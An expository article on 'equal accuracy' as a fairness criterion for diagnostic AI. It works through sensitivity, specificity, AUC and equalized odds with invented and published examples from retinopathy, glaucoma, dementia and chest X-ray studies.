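# Equal accuracy as a fairness criterion for diagnostic AI, and how it combines with sensitivity, specificity and AUC

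## Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC in one diagnostic test

Equal accuracy is a fairness criterion for classifiers. A diagnostic classifier is a program that sorts patients into those who have a disease and those who do not, often from an image such as a chest X-ray. It meets the criterion when it correctly classifies the same share of patients in every demographic group, such as groups defined by sex, age or skin tone. The criterion is also called "accuracy parity" or "overall accuracy equality".

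Some diagnostic models are much more accurate for one group of patients than for another. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) cites a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. After training on badly unbalanced data, the model was 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned ones. Few people would call that fair. But some researchers in medical imaging compare AUC instead, which measures how well a model ranks patients, and others choose among ten or more purpose-built fairness criteria. A model can pass on one measure and fail on another, mostly for arithmetic reasons, as a single invented test can show.

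### Scores and thresholds

Most diagnostic classifiers give each patient a score rather than a direct yes or no. The score is higher the more the patient's data look like disease. Suppose that healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred at 0, and sick patients' scores follow one centred at 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group score within one point of their centre. The curves overlap, and a score of 1 is as common among the sick as among the healthy, so it is no evidence for or against disease.

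Turning scores into diagnoses requires choosing a threshold. A score at or above the threshold usually counts as positive and a score below it as negative, which is the convention in the biostatistics text *Continuous diagnostic tests*.

A threshold of 1 is one standard deviation below the centre of the sick patients' curve. In any bell curve, 84.1% of the area lies above that point, so the test calls 84.1% of sick patients positive. This share is its sensitivity, or true positive rate. The threshold is also one standard deviation above the centre of the healthy patients' curve, so 84.1% of healthy patients score below it and correctly test negative. This share is the specificity. The other 15.9% of healthy patients get a false alarm, and this share is the false positive rate, which always equals one minus the specificity.

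Calculating sensitivity or specificity requires knowing who is really sick. In an invented test, this is given. A real study relies on a reference standard, such as a biopsy. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the disease is present. The invented test's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed because its two curves do. Bossuyt and colleagues take it as well established that in real tests both figures vary between settings, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had.

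### Results for 1,000 patients

Now give the test, still with its threshold at 1, to 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The prevalence, meaning the share of the group that has the disease, is 20%. Rounded to whole patients, the results are:

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 168 (true positives) | 127 (false positives) | 295 |
| Test negative | 32 (false negatives) | 673 (true negatives) | 705 |
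| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table and machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix. The columns give sensitivity (168 of 200 sick patients) and specificity (673 of 800 healthy ones). The rows show how often a positive or negative result is correct, which is what a patient receiving a result wants to know. Of the 295 people with a positive result, 168 are sick, so the positive predictive value is 57%. Of the 705 with a negative result, 673 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 95.5%. The positive predictive value is low, even though the test is right for about 84% of both the sick and the healthy, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by four to one and 127 of them test positive.

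Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly. Here that is 168 plus 673 out of 1,000, or 84.1%.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

The correct results come from two places. The number of true positives is the number of sick patients times the sensitivity, and the number of true negatives is the number of healthy patients times the specificity. Add the two, divide by the number of patients, and the result is an identity:

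accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Grunau and Linn (2018) derive the same formula in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* and include real data to test it. In a study of 350 patients, doctors compared an exercise electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion, with an angiogram as the reference standard. The electrocardiogram was positive in 137 of the 227 patients with coronary disease (a sensitivity of 60.35%) and negative in 112 of the 123 without it (a specificity of 91.06%). With the study's prevalence of 64.9%, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.649 × 0.6035 + 0.351 × 0.9106 = 0.711. This matches the direct count of 249 correct results out of 350, or 71.1%.

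Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, with weights set by the prevalence. At a threshold of 1, the invented test's sensitivity and specificity are equal, so the weights make no difference. They matter at a threshold of 1.5, where sensitivity falls to 69.1% and specificity rises to 93.3%. Among the 1,000 patients, the test now gets 138 sick and 747 healthy patients right. Accuracy rises from 84.1% to 88.5% because there are 74 fewer false alarms and only 30 more missed cases, and accuracy counts each of these as one error. Calling everyone healthy would be 80% accurate in this group but would miss every sick patient.

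The weights can also reflect how a study was designed. Grunau and Linn point out that researchers often determine the prevalence in a study by how many sick and healthy people they recruit, which depends partly on budget and convenience. Accuracy measured in such a study may not carry over to a clinic. It also may not carry over from one demographic group to another, because a test with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups can have different accuracies if their disease rates differ.

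If a study has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, each weight is one half and accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. This average, called balanced accuracy, is useful at any prevalence because its formula does not include prevalence. Raising the invented test's threshold from 1 to 1.5 lowers balanced accuracy from 84.1% to 81.2%, although it raises accuracy. The rule that calls everyone healthy has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Many studies set their threshold by Youden's criterion, which picks the point where sensitivity minus the false positive rate is greatest. Balanced accuracy is also highest at that point, which for this test is a threshold of 1.

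### The ROC curve and the area under it

Every threshold buys sensitivity at the price of specificity, or the reverse:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 73.9% | 88.2% |

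The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity (the second column) on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (the third column) on the horizontal axis, for all possible thresholds. At a very high threshold nobody tests positive, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs steeply because the first patients to test positive are nearly all sick. At a threshold of 2, half of the sick patients test positive but only 2.3% of the healthy ones do. The curve bends around a threshold of 1, where the false positive rate is 15.9% and sensitivity is 84.1%, then flattens towards the top right corner, where everyone tests positive. A test whose scores were unrelated to the disease would give a straight diagonal between the two corners, and a perfect test would give a curve that runs up the left side and then along the top.

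Each threshold gives one operating point on this curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all of them. The AUC is 0.5 for the useless test, 1 for the perfect test and 0.921 for the invented test.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. *Some proofs on ROC curves* contains a short derivation, which uses the following idea. For any healthy patient, the chance that a random sick patient scores at least as high is the sensitivity at that patient's score, which is the height of the curve at that point. Each healthy patient takes up an equal slice of the horizontal axis, since lowering the threshold past that patient's score adds one more false positive.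 The area is therefore the average height over all healthy patients, which is also the chance that a random sick patient outranks a random healthy one.

In the invented test, a random sick patient's score minus a random healthy patient's score follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.414. The sick patient ranks higher whenever this difference is above zero. Zero lies 1.414 standard deviations below the mean, and 92.1% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the AUC is 0.921.

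Hanley and McNeil also did this calculation with real readings. One reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases make 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. Counting ties as half, the reader ranked the abnormal scan higher in 89.3% of the pairs, which exactly matched the area under the curve that joins the reader's points with straight lines. This match does not depend on bell curves. A smooth curve fitted on the assumption of two bell curves gave a slightly larger area, 0.911. Hanley and McNeil report that medical imaging data tend to fit that assumption reasonably well, so the invented test is simplified but plausible.

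The AUC does not depend on a threshold or on prevalence, so it stays the same when either changes. For the same reason, the AUC alone does not determine how often a test is right. All five rows of the last table describe one test with one AUC, but its accuracy ranges from 59.5% to 88.5%.

### Equal accuracy and the accuracy gap

Write Y for a patient's true state (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), D for the test's result on the same scale, and A for the patient's group. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions, state equal accuracy as

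P(D = Y | A = a) = P(D = Y | A = a′)

Equal accuracy means that the probability that the result matches the truth is the same in every group. Their example is a medical diagnostic tool that works equally well for people of all races or genders. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same criterion in counts, requiring that true positives plus true negatives, divided by the number of people in the group, be equal across groups. Both teams qualify the criterion because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious, and Berk and colleagues want a weighted version where they are not.

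The accuracy gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. It is 12.5 percentage points for the retinopathy model, and it is zero when a classifier meets the criterion exactly. With three or more groups, the gap depends only on the highest and lowest accuracies, so a gap of 8 points may mean that one group is far behind the others or that the groups' accuracies are evenly spread.

The other measures have their own fairness criteria. Equalized odds requires sensitivity and specificity each to be the same in every group, and AUC parity requires the AUC to be the same in every group.

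### Other meanings of "accuracy"

Much of the medical literature uses "accuracy" far more loosely than this, as a general term for how well a test performs. The checklist of Bossuyt and colleagues requires a study of "diagnostic accuracy" to name at least one measure of accuracy. Its examples include sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUC, but not the share of correct results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) uses the term in the same way for AI. "Performance" is a safer word for this broader sense.

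Some sources use "accuracy" to mean the AUC. *Diagnostic tests 3*, a statistical note for doctors, says that the area under the curve is sometimes called "diagnostic accuracy", and Mitchell and colleagues describe the AUC as a measure of model accuracy. This usage has caused trouble in a dispute about the fairness of criminal risk scores. Dieterich and colleagues defended the scores by claiming "accuracy equity", because the AUCs were the same for black and white people. Berk and colleagues, discussing this defence, note that equal AUCs are formally a different property from equal overall accuracy.

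Even accuracy in the strict sense, the share of correct results, has two versions. Grunau and Linn separate "overall detection accuracy", which a researcher computes from the people in a study, from "overall diagnostic accuracy", which applies to the patients a doctor sees. The two are equal only if the prevalence is the same in both groups.

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) compares groups by accuracy in the strict sense, but under another name. The study used 193,311 chest X-rays and trained some of the models with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one patient's record. Its summary measure of "diagnostic accuracy" is the AUC. To compare groups, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues use the "statistical parity difference", which is P(Ŷ = 1) in the minority group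 minus P(Ŷ = 1) in the majority group. In most of the fairness literature, Ŷ = 1 stands for a positive prediction, and statistical parity (or demographic parity) means that the classifier gives positive results at the same rate in every group, whoever is actually sick. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues define Ŷ = 1 as a correct prediction, so their figure is a difference in accuracy.

The difference in accuracy between two groups can be far from the difference in their positive rates. Ricci Lara and colleagues give a toy example with two groups of 20 patients, 8 of them sick in one group and 4 in the other, and a classifier that makes no mistakes. The difference in accuracy is zero, but the positive rates are 40% and 20%, so the classifier fails statistical parity. In the chest X-ray study, the model trained without privacy protection had a "statistical parity difference" of +4.00 points for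 patients under 30 and −2.67 for those aged 80 and over. These are differences in accuracy, so they mean that the model is right more often about the young, not that it finds disease more readily in them, as the usual sense of the term would suggest.

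## The case for giving every group the same accuracy

People who favour equal accuracy argue that patients want the right diagnosis, and accuracy is the share of patients who get it. If a test is 84% accurate in one group of 1,000 patients and 74% accurate in another, it gives 160 wrong diagnoses in the first group and 260 in the second. The test serves the second group worse, and people can understand this comparison without knowing what an ROC curve is.

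Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, argue that all patients deserve equally accurate diagnoses. They also argue that equal accuracy is easier to interpret in a clinic than equalized odds because doctors and patients grasp it intuitively.

A related argument is that patients do not know before a test whether they are sick, so they cannot tell whether its sensitivity or its specificity applies to them. Accuracy is the chance, before the test, that the result will be correct.

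### When every error costs the same

Mitchell and colleagues reach the criterion from another direction. They begin with utility, meaning how much good or harm decisions do, and suppose that each group bears the consequences of the decisions about its own members. Fairness could then mean that average utility is the same in every group. For a diagnostic test, the average harm in a group is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

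If a missed case and a false alarm do the same harm, a group's average harm is proportional to its error rate, which is one minus its accuracy. Equal average harm across groups then requires equal accuracy. The derivation also assumes that the same mistake hurts everyone equally. Mitchell and colleagues question this with an example from lending, where being refused a loan for education does more damage than being refused one for a holiday home. In medicine, a missed case would similarly do more harm to someone who has little chance of a second test.

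Whether higher accuracy is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Raising the invented test's threshold from 1 to 1.5 made it more accurate because it produced 74 fewer false alarms and only 30 more missed cases. If a missed case is worse than about two and a half false alarms, that change does more harm than good.

According to Berk and colleagues, equal accuracy is not commonly used because it does not distinguish accuracy for one outcome from accuracy for the other. They were writing about decisions such as parole, where releasing someone who reoffends is a very different mistake from detaining someone who would not. Four years later, Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics*, adopted equal accuracy because, they said, it was the most widely used measure in the literature on bias. Neither team counts how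 often the measure is used, and popularity would be a weak reason to choose it anyway.

### The argument from antibody testing

A stronger reason comes from *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, in which Patrone, Bedekar and colleagues (2022) argue that accuracy is the basic quantity in diagnosis and that sensitivity and specificity are "subservient" to it. Their paper is about a saliva test for COVID-19 antibodies and doesn't address demographic groups.

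Patrone and colleagues start from the fact that sensitivity is a test's accuracy in a population where everyone is positive, and specificity is its accuracy where nobody is. Real populations lie in between. Either figure alone is easy to perfect, since calling everyone positive gives a sensitivity of 100%. A test with perfect sensitivity can still be wrong almost half the time. If 1% of people have the antibodies and the specificity is 50%, its accuracy is only 50.5%. They conclude that the main task is to classify samples correctly, which they call "of the utmost importance to patients". They accept changes in sensitivity and specificity with prevalence if more people get the right answer.

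This gives a rule for where to put the threshold. A sample counts as positive if the prevalence times the frequency of its reading among positive people is larger than one minus the prevalence times the frequency of that reading among negative people. For the invented test at a prevalence of 20%, the two products are equal at a score of 1.69. A threshold there classifies 888 of the 1,000 patients correctly, the most possible with this test. It also misses 76 of the 200 sick patients, compared with 32 at a threshold of 1.

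Patrone and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two figures may become unacceptably low when a disease is very rare or very common, and suggest setting a minimum for each. They also grant that it is sometimes more important to get one kind of patient right. This is a substantial concession, because it applies to screening for a dangerous disease.

The saliva paper also covers what to do with borderline samples. Its method withholds results for the samples it is least likely to classify correctly, but only as many as it needs to reach a target accuracy on the rest. Patrone and colleagues tested it on 279 samples they had not used to build it. The older cutoffs left 72 people without a result and got 206 of the other 207 right, while the new method left 39 without a result and got 238 of 240 right. For someone who just wants a correct answer, that is a clear improvement, even with one more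 error.

None of this yet supports *equal* accuracy. Patrone and colleagues argue for maximizing accuracy in one population, and doing that separately in two groups could easily produce different accuracies. Equal accuracy needs the further premise that groups should have equal shares of whatever patients care about most, and someone could reject that premise while accepting everything in the saliva paper.

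### An experiment with retinal images

The retinopathy model with the 12.5-point accuracy gap came from a 2021 experiment by Burlina and colleagues. They used ResNet50, then a standard image-recognition network, so their numbers do not describe current retinal AI. The experiment is still one of the clearest examples of a team aiming for equal accuracy and largely achieving it.

Burlina and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose. They sorted a public collection of 88,692 photographs of the retina by whether the patient had diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a doctor. The collection had no labels for race or skin colour, so a clinician labelled 1,555 images as coming from lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people, judging by the pigment, the blood vessels and the optic disc, and a second network labelled the rest. The training set included diseased and healthy retinas from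 lighter-skinned people but only healthy ones from darker-skinned people, while the test also included diseased retinas from darker-skinned people.

To fix this, the team used a generative model, a network that produces realistic artificial images from lists of numbers. Burlina and colleagues adjusted those numbers step by step to make a classifier more confident that the image had the missing feature, while trying to keep everything else the same. One method darkened artificial diseased retinas, and the other added signs of disease to artificial retinas of darker-skinned people. Each method supplied 10,660 images for the empty category, and the team trained a new network on each enlarged set.

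The test set had 400 real images, with 100 diseased and 100 healthy retinas from each group, so sensitivity and specificity convert directly into counts:

| Training images | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Missed cases (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lighter skin | 85% | 61% | 73.0% | 15 | 39 |
| Original | Darker skin | 35% | 86% | 60.5% | 65 | 14 |
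| Plus darkened diseased retinas | Lighter skin | 74% | 83% | 78.5% | 26 | 17 |
| Plus darkened diseased retinas | Darker skin | 56% | 86% | 71.0% | 44 | 14 |
| Plus dark retinas with added disease | Lighter skin | 78% | 66% | 72.0% | 22 | 34 |
| Plus dark retinas with added disease | Darker skin | 58% | 85% | 71.5% | 42 | 15 |

By the team's own criterion, adding disease to images of dark retinas was the better repair, because it cut the accuracy gap from 12.5 points to 0.5. Sensitivity in the darker-skinned group rose from 35% to 58%. On a larger set of 6,291 diseased retinas that the network had labelled as darker-skinned, it rose from 38% to 50%. The AUC gap also shrank, from 0.18 to 0.05. In this case, the accuracy gap reflected a real failure to detect disease in the darker-skinned group, and the repair reduced that failure.

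But the two groups do not get the same service, despite their nearly equal accuracy. Of the 100 darker-skinned patients with disease, the repaired model misses 42, compared with 22 of the lighter-skinned ones. The lighter-skinned group has 34 false alarms and the darker-skinned group has 15, so the total errors are nearly equal, at 56 and 57. Whether this is fair depends on whether 20 extra missed cases of a blinding disease are about as bad as 19 extra false alarms, which is hard to believe.

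The comparison between the two repairs also raises a problem for the criterion. Darkening diseased retinas left a gap of 7.5 points, so it is worse by this criterion, but it got 299 of the 400 images right, against 287 for the other repair. The repair with the smaller gap gives the darker-skinned group one more correct diagnosis and the lighter-skinned group 13 fewer. With 200 images per group, a good part of these differences could be chance, but a rule based only on the gap would make the same choice even if they were not.

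### The accuracy gap and equalized odds

Gu and colleagues went further by training models to reduce the accuracy gap, which they call MaxAccGap. They defend this measure with two claims about equalized odds, both wrong as stated.

The first argument for equal accuracy is that equalized odds allows large differences in accuracy. Gu and colleagues give the example of two groups with accuracies of 70% and 90%, which they say can both have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. This is impossible, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and a false positive rate of 0.2 means a specificity of 0.8. Both groups would therefore have an accuracy of 80%, whatever the weights.

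A test can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still be much more accurate in one group than in another. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 in both of two groups of 600 patients. If 100 patients in the first group are sick, the test correctly classifies 95 of them and 325 of the 500 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 420 out of 600, or 70%. If 500 patients in the second group are sick, it correctly classifies 475 of them and 65 of the 100 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 540 out of 600, or 90%.

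The general point holds, but a gap this large required fairly extreme numbers, with prevalences of one in six and five in six and a 30-point difference between sensitivity and specificity. Whether the example counts against equalized odds is also debatable, since in both groups a sick person has a 95% chance of detection and a healthy person has a 65% chance of an all-clear.

Changing the balance of sick and healthy patients in the data can change the accuracy gap but not equalized odds, because it leaves sensitivity and specificity the same but changes the weights that accuracy gives them. The second claim is the opposite, that the accuracy gap stays the same and equalized odds changes. Gu and colleagues count this as a strength of the accuracy gap, because it would then not depend on how the dataset was put together.

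In the retinal experiment, the accuracy gap between groups depends on how common disease is. Suppose the original model of Burlina and colleagues keeps its sensitivities and specificities, but the share of diseased images in both groups falls from 50% to 20%, which is more realistic because most retinas in the full collection are healthy. Accuracy becomes 65.8% for lighter-skinned patients and 75.8% for darker-skinned ones. The darker-skinned group goes from 12.5 points behind to 10 points ahead, although the model still misses 65% of that group's disease. The repaired model has a gap of only 0.5 points at 50% prevalence, but its gap also changes with prevalence. The darker-skinned group is 11.2 points ahead at 20% and 12.2 points behind at 80%.

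The claim does hold in one special case, where one group's lead in sensitivity equals its lead in specificity. The balance then makes no difference, because both parts of the average differ by the same amount.

There is also some tension in how Gu and colleagues treat prevalence. They reject demographic parity (equal positive rates) because disease is more common in some groups than in others, but those differences in prevalence also affect accuracy. They also write that a 10% accuracy gap in glaucoma translates into hundreds of preventable cases of blindness a year, which follows only if the gap consists of missed cases rather than false alarms.

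### Training a model to close the gap

Gu and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, to glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause permanent blindness. They trained it on 7,000 photographs of the back of the eye with accompanying clinical text, and held back 1,000 more patients for validation and 2,000 for testing. To reduce the computation needed for training, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 0.24% of the total.

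Training works by small adjustments, each of which follows the slope of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Accuracy is a poor loss because it has no useful slope. A patient's diagnosis is right or wrong, and a tiny adjustment usually changes nothing until it suddenly flips the answer. Gu and colleagues replace it with "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the true answer. If a patient has glaucoma and the model puts the chance at 51%, the ordinary count goes up by 1 and the soft one by 0.51. The soft gap is the highest group's soft accuracy minus the lowest group's, and the new loss is

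loss = ordinary prediction loss + λ × soft gap

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The extra term pushes probabilities for the true answer up in the worst-served group, pushes them *down* in the best-served group, and ignores any group in between. Levelling down, which means closing a gap by making things worse for the better-served group, earns as much credit in this term as helping the worst-served one. Only the ordinary prediction loss resists it.

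Soft accuracy also only loosely approximates accuracy. When a model is unsure, its probabilities cluster near 50%, so two groups can have almost the same soft accuracy even though their shares of right answers differ noticeably. The batch size may be another problem. Gu and colleagues trained on two patients at a time, and in about four out of five pairs both patients would belong to the same ethnic group. If the penalty is computed on each pair separately, it usually has no gap between groups to reduce.

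Their alternative is group reweighting, which does not use accuracy. It multiplies each group's average loss by the inverse of the group's share of the data, up to a limit of 10. Non-Hispanic patients, about 90% of the data, get a weight of 1.1. Hispanic patients (4.3%) and patients of unknown ethnicity (5.4%) both get the maximum weight of 10. As Gu and colleagues write the formula, these two groups carry about 95% of the total weight. A fourth version combines reweighting with the gap penalty.

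They report that reweighting cut the accuracy gap by 69%, from 3.80 points to 1.17, while overall accuracy stayed at about 53%.

### Which patients the 69% consists of

The patient counts below are reconstructed from the percentages Gu and colleagues published, but the gaps are the published figures. Group sizes of 76 Hispanic patients, 1,816 non-Hispanic patients and 108 patients of unknown ethnicity reproduce every group accuracy and every overall accuracy in their main results. *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision* (2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, and its figures of 4.0% Hispanic patients and 5.4% with no recorded ethnicity fit these sizes.

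| Version | Hispanic, correct of 76 | Unknown, correct of 108 | Non-Hispanic, correct of 1,816 | All, correct of 2,000 | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No glaucoma training | 41 | 54 | 908 | 1,003 | 3.95 |
| Ordinary training | 43 | 57 | 970 | 1,070 | 3.80 |
| Gap penalty (λ = 0.5) | 44 | 56 | 971 | 1,071 | 6.04 |
| Group reweighting | 41 | 57 | 965 | 1,063 | 1.17 |
| Both | 43 | 57 | 969 | 1,069 | 3.80 |

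With ordinary training, the model is most accurate for Hispanic patients and least accurate for patients of unknown ethnicity. Reweighting closes 69% of the gap between them, entirely because the model correctly diagnoses two fewer Hispanic patients (41 instead of 43). Correct diagnoses among patients of unknown ethnicity stay at 57. The model also correctly diagnoses five fewer non-Hispanic patients, so reweighting results in seven fewer correct diagnoses overall and no more in any group.

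This result is odd because the paper's stated concern is that AI will fail minorities. Hispanic patients get exactly as many correct diagnoses as they did before the model had any glaucoma training. The group at the bottom consists of people whose ethnicity was not recorded, so it is not a demographic group in the usual sense.

The gap penalty failed by just as small a margin. At λ = 0.5 it widened the gap to 6.04 points, which Gu and colleagues attribute to over-optimizing for the Hispanic group. The change amounts to one more Hispanic patient diagnosed correctly and one more patient of unknown ethnicity diagnosed incorrectly. The gap was 2.10 points at λ = 0.1 and 2.01 at λ = 1.0, so the penalty seemed to help when weak, hurt when moderate and help again when strong. Chance is the obvious explanation, because a single diagnosis changes the Hispanic group's accuracy by 1.3 points and each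 version was trained only once. The combined version did cut the gap between racial groups from 4.36 points to 1.74, again with slightly fewer correct diagnoses overall.

The larger problem is that none of these models can diagnose glaucoma. *MultiFair* (2025), a paper on fair medical classifiers that uses what appears to be the same data, reports that 50.5% of patients have glaucoma. Calling everyone sick would therefore give about 50% accuracy, and the best version in the table reaches only 53.55%. Better models are clearly possible. In the *MultiFair* experiments, ordinary networks given only the eye image had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82, and the paper's own model, which was also given the clinical notes, reached 0.91. If half the patients are sick and scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the invented test, the highest possible accuracy is about 72% to 74% for the image-only networks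 and 83% for the paper's model.

A coin toss is 50% accurate for every group, so it satisfies equal accuracy. A small gap in accuracy between groups is meaningful only if the accuracies are high enough to be useful, and small gaps are easiest to achieve when accuracy is too low to be useful.

### Where the criterion fits

Equal accuracy is a sensible goal when missed cases and false alarms do about the same harm. An antibody test for a past infection may come close to this, since a wrong result in either direction mainly misinforms the patient. Where the harms differ, one can weight the errors, as Berk and colleagues suggest. In the retinal experiment, the nearly equal model's 56 and 57 errors become 78 and 99 when each missed case counts as two false alarms, so the groups are no longer nearly equal.

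The criterion also requires one of two conditions. The first is that the disease is about equally common in the groups, so that accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity the same way in each. Burlina and colleagues met this condition by building a test set in which half of each group had the disease, but a clinic cannot select its patients this way. The second is that sensitivity and specificity are close to each other within each group, as they are in the invented test at a threshold of 1, so the weights hardly matter.

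Glaucoma is a poor fit on both counts. A missed case can end in blindness, while a false alarm usually ends in another eye examination. Gu and colleagues themselves say that glaucoma is two to three times as common among Hispanic people as among others.

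## The case for giving every group the same sensitivity and specificity

The repaired retinal model of Burlina and colleagues made nearly as many errors in one group as in the other, but it missed almost twice as many diseased eyes among darker-skinned patients. People who favour equal sensitivity and specificity object to adding missed cases and false alarms together, because they are different harms that fall on different people. On this view, one group's extra missed cases should not be offset by another group's extra false alarms.

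Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, explain why a missed case is often worse than a false alarm. If software that sorts patients by urgency wrongly calls a sick patient healthy, that patient drops down the queue and may get no treatment. A patient with a false alarm still sees a clinician, who can use symptoms and other tests to correct the mistake.

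Each diagnostic error affects someone who is either sick or healthy. A sick woman doesn't benefit when healthy women are correctly cleared, so the natural comparison is between her and a sick man. This answers the argument that patients care about accuracy because they don't know beforehand whether they are sick.

### Equalized odds and equal sensitivity

In the notation used earlier for equal accuracy, equalized odds consists of two conditions:

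P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a′)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a′)

Equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and equal specificity, so that in every group sick patients have the same chance of detection and healthy patients have the same chance of a false alarm. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the criterion in 2016, together with a weaker version, "equality of opportunity", that requires only equal sensitivity. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) note in *Fairness Metrics* that some authors call equalized odds "error rate balance".

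Ricci Lara and colleagues recommend fairness definitions such as equal sensitivity for diseases that are more common in some groups than in others. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so it doesn't depend on how common the disease is in each group. The flawless classifier that failed statistical parity in their toy example therefore satisfies equal sensitivity.

Equal sensitivity alone puts no limit on false alarms, so it is a poor criterion for a test whose positive results lead to surgery, though it suits one whose positive results lead only to a quick second look.

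### What a single figure can hide

Accuracy weights sensitivity by the prevalence, so when a disease is rare, accuracy barely reflects missed cases. At a threshold of 1.5, the invented test misses 30% of sick patients, yet its accuracy is 92.1% if 5% of patients are sick. If its sensitivity were 20 points lower in one group, that group's accuracy would fall by only one point. The distortion grows as the gap between sensitivity and specificity widens and as the prevalence moves away from 50%.

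Two recent medical models show how this can affect a comparison between groups. Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, used records of about 47,000 patients from Alzheimer's research centres in the United States. Their model finds the 100 past patients most similar to a new one on 20 measures, such as a short memory test and whether the person can still manage bills, and predicts dementia if most of them had it. Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, trained two neural networks to find cardiovascular disease in CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial. The figures below for the better network come from their counts of right and wrong results.

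| Model | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Men | 88.6% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Dementia | Women | 84.9% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Cardiovascular disease | White patients | 63.3% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Cardiovascular disease | Black patients | 84.5% | 83.3% | 83.6% |

Ez-zizi and colleagues tuned their model on the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the square root of their product), which is 0.811 for men and 0.850 for women. The ratio of the two is 0.955, well inside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that people often use as a rough test of parity. But the model gives a false alarm for 25.7% of men's records without dementia, against 14.9% of women's, and it misses 15.1% of women's dementia cases, against 11.4% of men's. These differences partly offset each other in the combined score. Ez-zizi and colleagues also report the separate figures, and note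 that a missed case can delay support while a false alarm can cause anxiety and a needless referral.

Accuracy is 7.6 points higher for women here, but the model is no worse for men who have dementia.

The cardiovascular model is slightly more accurate for White patients, but its sensitivity is 21 points higher for Black patients. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because only 84 of the Black patients' scans showed disease. Black patients without the disease also get more false alarms, at 16.7% against 10.4% for White patients. The model is more likely to give Black patients a positive result whether or not they have the disease, which helps those who are sick and harms those who are healthy. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this and might try to fix the wrong problem.

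The paper by Liang and colleagues is easy to misread because it calls the formula for equal accuracy "equalized odds" and swaps the labels for sensitivity and positive predictive value in its summary table.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The best-known case for comparing the two kinds of error separately is the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network of the time, on three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They also trained it on all three together. The network learned to recognize a list of diseases and the label "no finding", which means none of them is present.

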